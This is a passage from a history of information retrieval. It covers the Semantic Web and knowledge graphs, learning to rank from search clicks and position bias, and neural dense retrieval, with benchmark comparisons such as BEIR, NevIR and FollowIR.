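Later researchers got more from hand-built resources by combining them with statistics. In *Enhancing Information Retrieval Through Concept-Based Language Modeling and Semantic Smoothing*, Said Lhadj, Boughanem and Amrouche (2015) describe earlier results as mixed. They supplemented a hand-built resource with phrases that occurred often in the documents, because such resources generally lack new words and proper names. On two TREC collections, their model did significantly better than one based on single words.

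### The Semantic Web and its critics

WordNet describes words, but a program still has to work out what a document says about the things those words refer to. In May 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed with James Hendler and Ora Lassila that publishers should provide this information in a form programs can read. Their article in *Scientific American* describes a fictional brother and sister arranging physical therapy for their mother. A software agent finds well-rated providers who are within 20 miles of her home and covered by her insurance, and fits the appointments into the family's schedules.

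A publisher would write facts in a standard format as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Every part would have its own web address, to prevent confusion between different things with the same name. An ontology would define the categories and give rules for reasoning with them. Kirk's paper could have triples such as these:

- Kirk's paper – is about – huts
- hut – is a kind of – dwelling

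Given the rule that a document about a kind of thing is also about the broader category, a program could conclude that the paper is about dwellings. Someone would have to add the fact that the huts are cheap to build before the program could conclude that too.

The writer Cory Doctorow attacked such hopes in his 2001 essay *Metacrap*. He argued that people lie in descriptions of their own pages to attract visitors, and that they are careless even when accuracy would make them money. A search for "plam" on eBay found nine listings that misspelled the Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, as "Plam Pilot". He also thought no scheme of categories is neutral. Each maker of washing machines, for instance, would want a scheme that favoured the strengths of its own models.

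Clay Shirky, who wrote about the internet, objected in 2003 to the reasoning itself. If one site states that the creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn, and another that people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent, a program could conclude that Shirky has the accent. But people say things like the second statement without meaning that they hold for everyone, and he argued that most of what people know is similarly partial or dependent on context.

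Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, put practical objections to Berners-Lee at a conference in 2006. He said that millions of webmasters could not write correct HTML, the basic language of web pages, let alone add triples. He added that market leaders had little reason to adopt a shared standard, and that Google already dealt every day with people trying to deceive it. In the same year Berners-Lee, with Nigel Shadbolt and Wendy Hall, acknowledged that the idea remained largely unrealised.

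These objections apply most strongly to a web where everyone describes everything, and matter less if publishers describe a few kinds of things and benefit from doing it accurately. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced schema.org, a shared vocabulary for marking up items such as recipes, events and products. A restaurant that uses it to give its opening hours has good reason to get them right.

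### From the Knowledge Web to the Knowledge Graph

In an essay written in 2000, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis imagined a tutor named Aristotle that would know what a learner already understood and find the explanation that suited them best. It would draw on a "Knowledge Web", a central, shared database of ideas and explanations that a computer could read. Hillis intended the tutor for people who could not yet say exactly what they needed to learn.

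His company Metaweb, founded in 2005, opened Freebase in 2007 as a public database that anyone could edit. Much of its material came from Wikipedia. Freebase contained facts about people, places, films and other entities, but not the explanations that the tutor would have needed. By 2008 it had more than 125 million facts. Each entity had its own identifier and could belong to several types at once, so contributors could list Arnold Schwarzenegger as both an actor and a politician.

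Google bought Metaweb in 2010, hoping to answer queries such as "actors over 40 who have won at least one Oscar". A word-matching engine can only look for a page that contains such a list. A program with a graph of facts can compile the list itself by starting from the award, following the links to its winners, keeping the actors and checking their dates of birth.

Google introduced the Knowledge Graph in May 2012, drawing on Freebase, Wikipedia and other sources. It had more than 500 million entities and 3.5 billion facts and relationships. Google summed up the change as "things, not strings". Someone who typed "taj mahal" might want the monument in India, a musician or a casino, and the graph had a separate entry for each. The search page could show a panel of facts about the most likely one and offer the others as alternatives.

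### Why named things were easier than open topics

The Taj Mahal example involves a choice of sense, as "swing" does in WordNet. The monument, the musician and the casino are different things, so a searcher shown all three can choose at once. But the senses of an ordinary word often overlap. "Housing" can mean houses, the provision of houses or a policy on providing them, and a document may be about all of these, so the system can't offer a short list of separate alternatives.

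People also disagree more about topics. Two editors can check a monument's location or an actor's date of birth and will normally agree, but they cannot look up whether a paper on reed huts is about low-cost construction. Cleverdon's figures had already shown how little two indexers may agree. Shirky argued in 2005 that fixed categories work well when the things being classified are stable and have clear boundaries, and when experts classify them for users who know the scheme. Unlike the chemical elements, the subjects of books do not meet these conditions. Shirky pointed out that the Library of Congress's history scheme places the Balkan Peninsula on the same level as Asia and Africa because the scheme has to organise shelves of books.

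Writing knowledge by hand was expensive in either case. Heiko Paulheim estimated in 2018 that entering a statement in a large knowledge graph by hand costs 2 to 6 dollars, while extracting one with a program costs 1 to 15 cents. Facts about entities are worth the expense more often than subject codes for documents, because many people look up the same facts. Google reported that its panel on the actor Tom Cruise contained the answers to 37% of the next queries that people typed about him. A document's subject code helps only the few searchers who need that document, and someone has to code each new document separately.

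Coverage was poor for less famous entities. Google researchers found in 2014 that 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth. A fuller graph would still not have been enough for open topics. A searcher could use it to look up where Madagascar is and what reed is, but "cheap production methods for simple prefabricated housing" is not an entity with properties. The searcher needs a document to read, and Google still had to find it by ranking pages.

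## Inferring intent from clicks, 1998 to 2018

The words "taj mahal" don't show which meaning a searcher has in mind, but a large search engine has a record of what earlier searchers did after typing them. Around 1998, search companies began to use such records to rank results. The method resembles Rocchio's relevance feedback, except that searchers don't deliberately mark results as relevant, and one person's actions change the results for others.

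### Broder's three kinds of query

Research on retrieval had assumed that people search because they want information. Andrei Broder, who worked at AltaVista before moving to IBM, thought this was often untrue of the web. Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) divides queries by the searcher's intent:

- Navigational: the person wants to reach a particular site. Someone who types "compaq" probably wants the computer maker's home page.
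- Informational: the person wants to learn something that they assume is on one or more pages, as with "normocytic anemia".
- Transactional: the person wants to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

A navigational query usually has only one right result, while an informational query may have many. For a transactional query, the searcher may care most about price or speed of service, which a general search engine usually has no data on.

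Broder estimated how common each kind of query was in two ways. In 2001 AltaVista showed a pop-up survey to randomly chosen users. About 10% answered, giving 3,190 valid responses. Broder also classified 400 queries from a day's log, leaving out sexual queries and those not in English.

| Type of query | Survey | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | 39% (estimate) | 48% |
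| Transactional | 36% (estimate) | 30% |

Both sets of figures are approximate. Broder couldn't find a simple survey question to separate informational from transactional searches, so he estimated their shares from 200 queries that respondents had explained in their own words. For the log he had only the queries, and he called inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess". Still, informational queries made up less than half of the total by both methods.

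The query "Greyhound Bus" shows why Broder had to guess. He lists it as navigational, with the bus company's home page as the probable target. But someone who wants to buy a ticket could type the same two words, which would make the query transactional, and a booking page would serve that person better. The engine can't distinguish the two cases from the query alone, but clicks may show how common each one is.

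### How a click becomes a training example

The first web search engines relied mostly on the text of pages. A second generation, which Broder dates to 1998 and 1999, added evidence from outside the page. Google was the first to make links between pages a primary factor in ranking, and DirectHit concentrated on clicks.

A ranking program combines many pieces of evidence about a document, such as its BM25 score and the number of links to it. To learn how much weight to give each, it needs examples of good and bad results for real queries. Paid assessors can provide these examples, but this is slow and expensive. *Google is magical*, an internal Google presentation from 2017, explains how searchers can provide them instead. It treats a page of ten links as an implicit question, "Which result is best?" Searchers get some background from the titles and extracts, and answer by clicking.

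The simplest way to use clicks is to count every clicked result as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. That would work if people read the whole list and ignored the order.

### The eye-tracking study

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested how people read a list of search results. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google, and got usable eye-movement recordings from 29. Judges later saw the results in random order and ranked them by how promising they looked.

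The students tended to read from top to bottom and looked at few results below the one they clicked. They looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more often. This could mean that the first result was usually better, or that the students trusted Google to put the best result first.

To find out which, the researchers tested a second group of students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. Of the sixteen students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. The table covers the cases where the judges preferred one of the top two results to the other.

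| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Cases | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | first | 36 | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | second | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | first | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | second | 36 | 10 | 7 |

In the remaining cases the students clicked both results or neither. Position affected which result they chose when they clicked only one of the two. They usually chose the first, even when the judges preferred the second. Relevance also mattered, since with the top two swapped, the first result got 15 of 16 single clicks when it was better and 10 of 17 when it was worse.

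Reversing the whole list moved the average position of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students did look further when the top results were poor. They also chose worse results. Among clicks on the first five positions, the chosen result had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 for the other students. A click on one result therefore depends partly on the other results on the page. Google's notes on logs and ranking (2023), which the US Justice Department published, give the extreme case that if someone clicks three results, all three are probably bad.

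The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only five or six students. But the study gives good reason not to treat every click as a sign that the result is relevant.

Joachims and colleagues proposed treating clicks as comparisons. If a student clicks results 1, 3 and 5, they have probably seen results 2 and 4 and passed over them. A program can therefore infer that 3 is better than 2, and that 5 is better than 2 and 4. It infers nothing from the click on result 1, which may reflect trust in the ranking. In the first experiment, these comparisons agreed with the judges' 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

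The method is flawed because every comparison favours a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) that a program trained only on such comparisons tends to reverse the order of the list.

### A correction for position bias

People are more likely to click results near the top partly because they are more likely to look at them, an effect known as position bias. The 2016 paper describes a different remedy, which is to divide each click by the probability that a searcher looks at that position.

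Suppose 1,000 people search for "prefabricated housing". All of them look at the first result, a manufacturer's page, but only 200 look at the fourth, a building guide.

| | Manufacturer's page, position 1 | Building guide, position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Probability that a searcher looks | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Corrected clicks | 300 ÷ 1.0 = 300 | 120 ÷ 0.2 = 600 |

Only 200 people saw the guide, and 120 of them clicked it. If everyone had seen it, about 600 would have done so.

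The program then looks for the order in which relevant results have the lowest position numbers. It multiplies each result's new position by its clicks, adds up the products and prefers the smaller total. If it can only keep these two results where they are or exchange them, the totals are:

| | Keep the order | Exchange the two |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 1 × 300 + 4 × 120 = 780 | 4 × 300 + 1 × 120 = 1,320 |
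| Corrected clicks | 1 × 300 + 4 × 600 = 2,700 | 4 × 300 + 1 × 600 = 1,800 |

Raw clicks favour the existing order, while corrected clicks favour moving the guide to the top.

The operator can estimate the probabilities with a small experiment that randomly moves results from different positions to the top. But the method works only if searchers have some chance of seeing every relevant result. The simplest version also assumes that people click every relevant result they look at and no others. The students in the eye-tracking study often looked at both top results and still clicked the worse one, so this version would count some clicks made out of trust as signs of relevance. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel suggest using more elaborate models of clicking to deal with trust.

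Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025) quotes a court exhibit about an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. The link's position biased the measure, so Google too had to adjust for it.

### What the court found about Google

Much of the public evidence about clicks at this scale comes from the antitrust case that the US government and many states brought against Google. The judge ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. His findings about click data draw heavily on testimony by people who had worked on Google's search engine.

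As well as the clicks themselves, click data includes how long someone hovers over a result, how they scroll, and whether and how quickly they return to the results page. Google's Navboost system records which documents people click after each query. Google trained it on 18 months of data until 2017, and has used 13 months since then. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google does in 13 months.

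Another system learns which words should be prominent on pages relevant to a query, such as "White House" for "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue". Google learns these links from user data, whereas thesaurus makers wrote them by hand. It also learns from people's corrections, because someone who misspells a word and then retypes the query correctly gives Google an example of both forms.

The judge found that user data directly improves search quality at every stage, from choosing which pages to crawl to ranking the results. He accepted that each extra piece of data eventually adds less, but found it far from clear when this happens. Newer systems that generalise from examples need up to a billion examples, while older systems need up to a trillion. The newer systems had not replaced Navboost by the 2023 trial.

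These findings leave little doubt that clicks improved Google's results. Google's engineers had discussed among themselves how closely a click matches what a searcher wants, a question the judge did not have to decide.

### Relevance, attractive titles and habit

Suppose someone searches for "cheap housing" and clicks a result called "The family who built a house for $200". The log records the same click whether the page is relevant, the title attracted them before they could read the page, or they habitually click the first result.

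In the eye-tracking study, attractive titles had little effect on the accuracy of comparisons based on clicks. These comparisons agreed with the judges about 3% less often when the judges assessed whole pages instead of titles and extracts, and this drop was not statistically significant for any single method. But most of the questions were simple ones about facts and home pages, so there was little opportunity for misleading titles to attract clicks.

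Habitual clicking is hard to detect because it can look like good judgement. Joachims and colleagues tested a method that assumed a clicked result was better than the unclicked one just below it. They calculated that the method would agree with the judges 62.4% of the time even if everyone blindly clicked the first result. Google's order was already fairly good, so those clicks would appear to confirm it even though nobody had chosen between the results.

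What people do after a click gives some further evidence. Someone who returns to the results at once was probably disappointed, although the page may have answered a simple question immediately. Time spent reading is ambiguous too. Joachims and colleagues cite a study by Kelly and Belkin in which reading time did not indicate relevance because it varied so much between people and tasks.

A ranker trained only to attract clicks isn't trained to distinguish between these causes. If it uses raw clicks, the first result can stay first because its position attracts clicks. Correcting for position can reduce this effect, but it doesn't correct for misleading titles and can even make them a bigger problem, because it gives more weight to the clicks they get lower down the list.

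In *Unified Click Prediction*, an internal Google presentation from January 2016 that the Justice Department published in 2023, senior engineer Eric Lehman considered what would happen if showing people what they want to click were the ultimate goal. He expected such a system to promote click-bait, appealing but irrelevant results, and pornography, and to demote official pages. He called clicks a "proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for the real goal, as reward functions are in AI systems.

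He nevertheless recommended predicting clicks, boosting the results that people were likely to click, and then patching problems with quality and relevance, as Google had done for years. He called this "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." Engineers could check exactly whether their click predictions had improved, whereas search quality involved several measures and some intangibles. But a misleading title that attracts many clicks counts as a success by this measure, so someone has to find the problem by other means. Google continued to use human evaluation to test whole systems.

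### The case for behavioural data

Lehman's main argument was that Google had far more clicks than human ratings, about 100 billion compared with about a million. In his example, clicks showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for queries that begin with "dr". Some of these searchers presumably wanted a vet. A set of human-rated examples contained only a couple of relevant cases, while the click data contained about a million. Assessors could have recognised the problem if asked about it, but someone would have had to think of it first.

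Click data is also current, because Google was receiving about a billion new examples of user behaviour every day. If a new film takes its title from an ordinary word, people who type that word may start clicking different results the same day, long before assessors receive new instructions. The court found that systems like Navboost could still do better than large language models at keeping results fresh.

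Behaviour can also reveal needs that people don't write down. An assessor who rates results for "python" has to guess what proportion of searchers want the snake, but each searcher who clicks acts on their own need. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel argue that using clicks removes much of this guesswork. People may also leave out some needs when asked directly. Broder found that queries with sexual content made up about 12% of AltaVista's log but under 1% of the queries in his survey, a difference he attributed to who chose to respond.

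A click doesn't require the searcher to describe anything, which helps people with the kind of need Belkin studied. But the planner at the aid agency can click only what the engine shows her, and a search for "prefabricated housing" may not bring up Kirk's paper. If she then tries "reed huts" and clicks the paper, the engine can connect it with her first query, though this still depends on somebody thinking of the right words. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007), a follow-up to the eye-tracking study, found that comparisons based on clicks were also reasonably accurate across a series of reworded queries.

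In December 2016 Lehman told colleagues at a meeting, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He explained in his slides, *Ranking*, that Google mostly watched how people reacted to a document and memorised their responses. He warned that this could fail when a document was new, had recently changed or rarely appeared in results, which would probably be true of a paper on the reed huts of Madagascar.

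## Neural networks that embed meaning, 2013 to 2024

Click records can't help with a query that nobody has typed before, so a search system has to rely mostly on the words of the query and the documents. Google reported in October 2019 that such queries made up 15% of its searches, in a company post titled *Understanding searches better than ever before*. From 2013 researchers trained neural networks to turn words, and later whole queries and documents, into embeddings. In 2020 one such system clearly beat BM25 at finding answers in Wikipedia, but within a year a wider test showed that this advantage often disappeared on other kinds of text.

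### From word vectors to whole sentences

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that trains a small network to predict which words occur near each other. The network keeps a list of numbers for each word and adjusts it whenever a prediction is wrong. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, as in latent semantic indexing, but word2vec could learn from billions of words.

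Like the earlier method, it gives a word such as "housing" only one list of numbers for all its meanings. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" get similar numbers because they occur in similar sentences. A system that represents a query by averaging its word vectors also loses the word order.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, gives a word a different embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) depending on the sentence. It is a transformer, a type of network that processes each word in relation to all the others. "Housing" therefore gets one embedding in "pump housing" and another in "prefabricated housing".

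Google illustrates the benefit of BERT with the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The searcher is a Brazilian who wants to visit the United States, but Google used to return results about US citizens travelling to Brazil. BM25 ignores word order, so it could not have distinguished between the two directions of travel. With BERT, Google could work out the direction from the word "to".

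For another query, about parking on a hill with no curb, the older systems gave too much weight to "curb" and ignored "no". Engadget's *Google now understands more conversational search queries* (2019) describes a third, "Can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", which used to return general results about filling prescriptions.

Google expected BERT to help it better understand one in ten English searches in the United States. Google's blog post about the change gives selected examples but no measurements. One example is a failure: for "what state is south of Nebraska", BERT's top answer was a community called South Nebraska.

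### Dense retrieval step by step

BERT can read a query and a document together, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too long. Dense retrieval avoids the problem by computing the document embeddings in advance. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe a system known as DPR that works as follows:

1. A program cuts the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
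2. A passage encoder, which is a version of BERT, turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers. The system stores these lists as its index.
3. When someone asks a question, a second version of BERT, the question encoder, turns it into another 768 numbers.
4. The system scores a passage by the inner product of the two lists. It multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, does the same for the remaining pairs, and adds up the results.
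5. The system returns the passages with the highest scores.

Calculating all 21 million inner products for every question would be slow, which had also been a problem for latent semantic indexing. DPR instead uses FAISS, a library for nearest-neighbour search. Its index links each passage to others with similar embeddings, and a search follows the links towards the question's embedding. The search may miss a close passage, but it looks at only a small part of the collection, which let DPR process 995 questions a second. Computing the embeddings took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the links took another 8.5 hours. An inverted index of the same passages took about half an hour to build.

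The two encoders have to learn to put a question near the passages that answer it. Each training example consists of a question q, a relevant passage p⁺ and several irrelevant passages p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce a quantity called the contrastive loss:

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) ÷ ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + e^sim(q, p₁⁻) + … + e^sim(q, pₙ⁻) ) ]

Here sim is the inner product. When the relevant passage scores far above the others, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Suppose the relevant passage scores 4 and two irrelevant ones score 2 and 1. The fraction is 54.6 ÷ 64.7, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the first irrelevant passage scored 5 instead of 2, the loss would be 1.33, and training would push that passage away from the question.

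The choice of irrelevant passages used in training strongly affects retrieval. The method that needs the least computation processes 128 questions together and treats the passages for the other 127 as irrelevant to each. Trained this way, DPR found an answer in its top 20 passages for 73.0% of development-set questions. The figure rose to 78.0% when Karpukhin and colleagues added, for each question, one passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. To reject these passages, the encoders had to learn more than which passages share words with the question.

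Three of the five sets of questions came with answers but no suitable passages, so BM25 also supplied the relevant passages for these sets. The researchers used the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer, and discarded the question if none of the top 100 contained it. This removed some of the questions on which word matching fails, from which the encoders could have learned the most about different wordings.

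### DPR against BM25

Karpukhin and colleagues report that DPR, trained only on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real Google searches, found an answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of the test questions. BM25 did so for 59.1%. Training on 1,000 examples was enough for DPR to beat BM25 on the development questions.

In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with their own software. They reproduced DPR's results, but BM25 scored nearly seven points higher on average than the original paper had reported. They couldn't find out why, because the code for the original BM25 tests wasn't available. The table shows the percentage of questions with an answer in the top 20, for a version of DPR trained on all the sets except SQuAD.

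| Questions | BM25, first report | BM25, repeated | DPR, repeated | DPR and BM25 combined, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

On TriviaQA, DPR's lead shrank from about 12 points to 2.5. DPR lost on SQuAD, and in the original paper it lost even after training on SQuAD. SQuAD's question writers had the passages in front of them, so they tended to reuse the passages' words. Critics of the first Cranfield test had worried about the same kind of reuse.

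BM25 and DPR fail on different questions. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 returned a passage about British Cycling that repeats the names of both countries, while DPR returned one about the Irish Sea. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 matched the rare name and found the answer, while DPR returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

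### BEIR and text of an unfamiliar kind

DPR was trained and tested on mostly similar kinds of questions, and all the passages came from Wikipedia. Most organisations that want to search their own documents have no training questions. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested how well ten systems would work in that situation. They assembled 18 sets of queries and documents, including biomedical papers, tweets, financial questions and arguments. Most of the neural systems had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries and matching passages.

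BEIR's measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. In the simplest case, a relevant document at position i adds 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the highest total possible. If a system ranks a query's only two relevant documents first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. Ranking them first and second would give the highest possible total, 1.63, so the score is 0.92.

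| System | Score on MS MARCO | Average on BEIR compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | |
| DPR | 0.177 | −47.7% |
| TAS-B, a later dense retriever | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| BM25, reranked by a cross-encoder | 0.413 | +11% |

TAS-B scored far above BM25 on the kind of text it was trained on, but slightly below it on average on other kinds of text. On one set of biomedical questions, TAS-B scored 0.383 and BM25 scored 0.465. BM25 does not go out of date, because it is not trained and just counts the words in whatever collection it searches.

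The comparison was somewhat biased against the neural systems. For many of the sets, people had judged only documents that word matching had found, and BEIR counts an unjudged document as irrelevant. In a set on COVID-19, nobody had judged 31.8% of TAS-B's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. After Thakur and colleagues judged the unjudged documents, BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668, and that of the dense retriever ANCE rose from 0.654 to 0.735. The averages in the table therefore probably understate how well dense retrieval worked.

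Later dense retrievers overtook BM25 on BEIR. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 retrievers with the same set-up on 14 of the BEIR sets. DPR scored 0.251, BM25 scored 0.427 and NV-Embed-v2, which adapts a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.612. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, list a score of 0.628 for a still larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on slightly different sets.

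These scores don't always show how well a system handles unfamiliar text. Abdallah and colleagues trained their own model on questions from several of BEIR's collections. They removed queries that also occur in BEIR's tests, but the remaining questions were still of the same kinds. The 2021 result is therefore still a useful warning for anyone whose documents are unlike a model's training data.

### Cross-encoders, ColBERT and SPLADE

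Dense retrieval is fast because the two encoders work separately, but the passage encoder therefore has to summarise each passage without access to the question. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) found that retrieval with these embeddings gets worse relative to BM25 as passages get longer. Other designs keep more detail but need more computation or storage.

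A cross-encoder reads the query and one document as a single text, so it can compare every word of one with every word of the other. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) treats it as the upper limit of what retrieval can achieve. But it can't process documents before the query arrives, so systems use it only for reranking. In BEIR, BM25 chose 100 documents and the cross-encoder reordered them. Reranking can't recover a document that BM25 failed to find, such as Kirk's paper on reed mat huts in the search for prefabricated housing.

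ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes the document's token embeddings in advance, like a dense retriever, and compares them with the query's tokens at search time. If the query's embeddings are u₁ to uₘ and the document's are v₁ to vₙ, the score is

MaxSim = Σᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

For each query token, the system finds the most similar document token, then adds up the similarity scores of these matches. The table uses invented similarities for the query "cheap housing" and part of Kirk's title.

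| Query token | reed | mat | huts | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| housing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score is 1.2, mostly because "huts" matches "housing". Like BM25, the method adds up a separate contribution from each query word, but it counts near matches as well as exact ones.

Storing an embedding for every token takes a lot of space. Thakur and colleagues measured the costs for a million short documents. (ColBERTv2, a later version, compresses its embeddings.)

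| System | Index size | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.4 GB | 20 ms, ordinary processor |
| TAS-B | 3 GB | 14 ms, graphics processor |
| ColBERT | 20 GB | 350 ms, graphics processor |
| BM25 with cross-encoder | 0.4 GB | 450 ms, graphics processor |

SPLADE uses a neural network to improve an inverted index. For each text, the network assigns a weight to every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and parts of words. Most weights are zero, but some words that don't occur in the text get a positive weight. Kirk's title might get weights for "housing" and "build" as well as "huts". The system stores these weights in postings lists and looks them up as it would ordinary words. A person can read the weighted words to see why a document matched, which is impossible with 768 unlabelled numbers.

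In Velev's tests, SPLADE-v3 scored 0.508 on BEIR and beat all the other retrievers on MS MARCO. On a set of web queries from TREC, it scored 0.725 and took 126 milliseconds per query. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.753 but took 1,292 milliseconds.

### Fusing two rankings

Since BM25 and DPR fail on different questions, a system can run both. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the top 20 lists from the two methods had less than 10% of their combined passages in common. The researchers merged the lists by adding the scores:

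score = sim(q, p) + α × BM25(q, p)

The setting α determines how much weight word matching gets. Its best value, tuned separately for each set of questions, was 2.00 for SQuAD, where BM25 was the better method, and between 0.95 and 1.30 for the others. Combining the two methods beat the better one on all five sets, although the gain on CuratedTREC was not statistically significant.

Tuning α requires questions with known answers. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common alternative, uses only each document's position in the two lists. It scores a document by adding 1 ÷ (60 + position) for each list. A document in third place on both lists scores 0.032, while one that is first on one list and fiftieth on the other scores 0.025. The method favours documents that both systems rank fairly high.

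The fusion method also gives a weak system as much weight as a strong one. In *MuninAI* (2026), BM25 scored 0.652 by itself on a test of scientific claims and 0.621 after fusion with SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the drop may be due to chance, but fusion did not improve the score.

Fusion is still useful when the two methods have different strengths. Abdallah and colleagues trained a dense model and a ColBERT model on the same data. The dense model did better on long queries, such as a whole argument, and the ColBERT model did better when the answer depended on a single name or phrase. Their combined model stores both kinds of embedding in one index. It scored 0.598 on BEIR with 179 million parameters, and every higher-scoring model in their comparison had at least 1.5 billion.

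### Similar documents that the searcher does not want

A document can be very similar to a query and still be wrong for the person searching. "Huts that need a foundation" and "huts that need no foundation" are about the same subject and differ by one word, but a builder who wants one has no use for the other.

In 2023 Orion Weller and colleagues published NevIR, a test using pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two questions, one for each document, and a system succeeds only if it ranks the right document first both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A system that ignores the negation never succeeds, because it puts the same document first for both questions. Most systems did no better than guessing, and many did worse. Dense retrievers and learned word weights did worst, ColBERT did somewhat better, and cross-encoders did best, though even the strongest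 got only about half the pairs right. When Coen van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, language models that compare several documents at once did better still, but not as well as people.

The order of these results fits the models' designs. A cross-encoder can connect "no" in the query with "foundation" in the document, while a dense retriever has to fit the negation into a summary of the whole text. Training probably contributes too. If most of the irrelevant passages in training are about other subjects, an encoder can identify the right one by its subject, so training does little to teach it to represent "not".

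FollowIR tests whether a retriever follows detailed instructions. It takes its instructions from TREC's notes for assessors, like the one that excluded hair loss from drug therapy. It runs each query twice, first with the original instructions and then with a stricter version that excludes some of the documents that were relevant. The retriever should rank those documents lower the second time.

The measure, p-MRR, compares each such document's old and new positions. A document that moves down from position 5 to position 10 scores 1 − 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, and one that moves up from 10 to 5 scores 5 ÷ 10 − 1 = −0.5. Published averages multiply this by 100, so they can range from −100 to 100. A retriever that ignores the change scores about 0.

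| Retriever | p-MRR | Ordinary ranking score on FollowIR |
|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, learned word weights | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| GritLM, based on a language model | 5.5 | 27.6 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.4 | 26.8 |
| BM25 | −2.3 | 16.7 |

In Velev's 2026 tests of 33 retrievers, SPARTA had the highest p-MRR, but it ranked documents poorly to begin with, so the changes in its rankings mean little. GritLM had the best ordinary score and one of the best p-MRRs, but even GritLM moved the excluded documents only slightly. NV-Embed-v2, the best system on BEIR, hardly responded to the stricter instructions.

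BRIGHT, published in 2024 by Hongjin Su and colleagues, is a retrieval benchmark in which identifying the relevant documents takes some reasoning. Its 1,384 queries cover subjects such as economics, psychology, mathematics and programming. For example, someone may describe a problem with their code when the useful page explains a function that isn't mentioned in the question. A leading embedding model of the time scored 0.183 on BRIGHT, compared with 0.590 on ordinary retrieval tests. ReasonIR, an embedding model trained on such questions, had a reported score of 0.299 in 2025, or 0.369 with reranking.

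Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for documents that embeddings regularly miss. They took pairs of subjects that a knowledge graph connects, such as a church and Romanesque architecture, and used the Wikipedia introduction to one to search for the other among 800 candidates. Contriever, a dense retriever, put the right one in its top 50 only about 11% of the time, when chance would give about 6%. The misses were partly predictable from the embeddings. Adding background information to documents that mention hard-to-find subjects raised nDCG@10 by 0.045 on average across eight retrievers and three tests, including BRIGHT. The added text states connections that the documents had left out, as an indexer did by giving the paper on reed huts the key term LOW COST.

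### Searching with a hypothetical answer

A short question and the document that answers it are different kinds of text, even if they share a subject. HyDE, which Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a language model write a made-up document that answers the question. An encoder turns this document into an embedding, and the system returns the real documents whose embeddings are closest to it. The made-up document may contain false statements, but the searcher never needs to see it.

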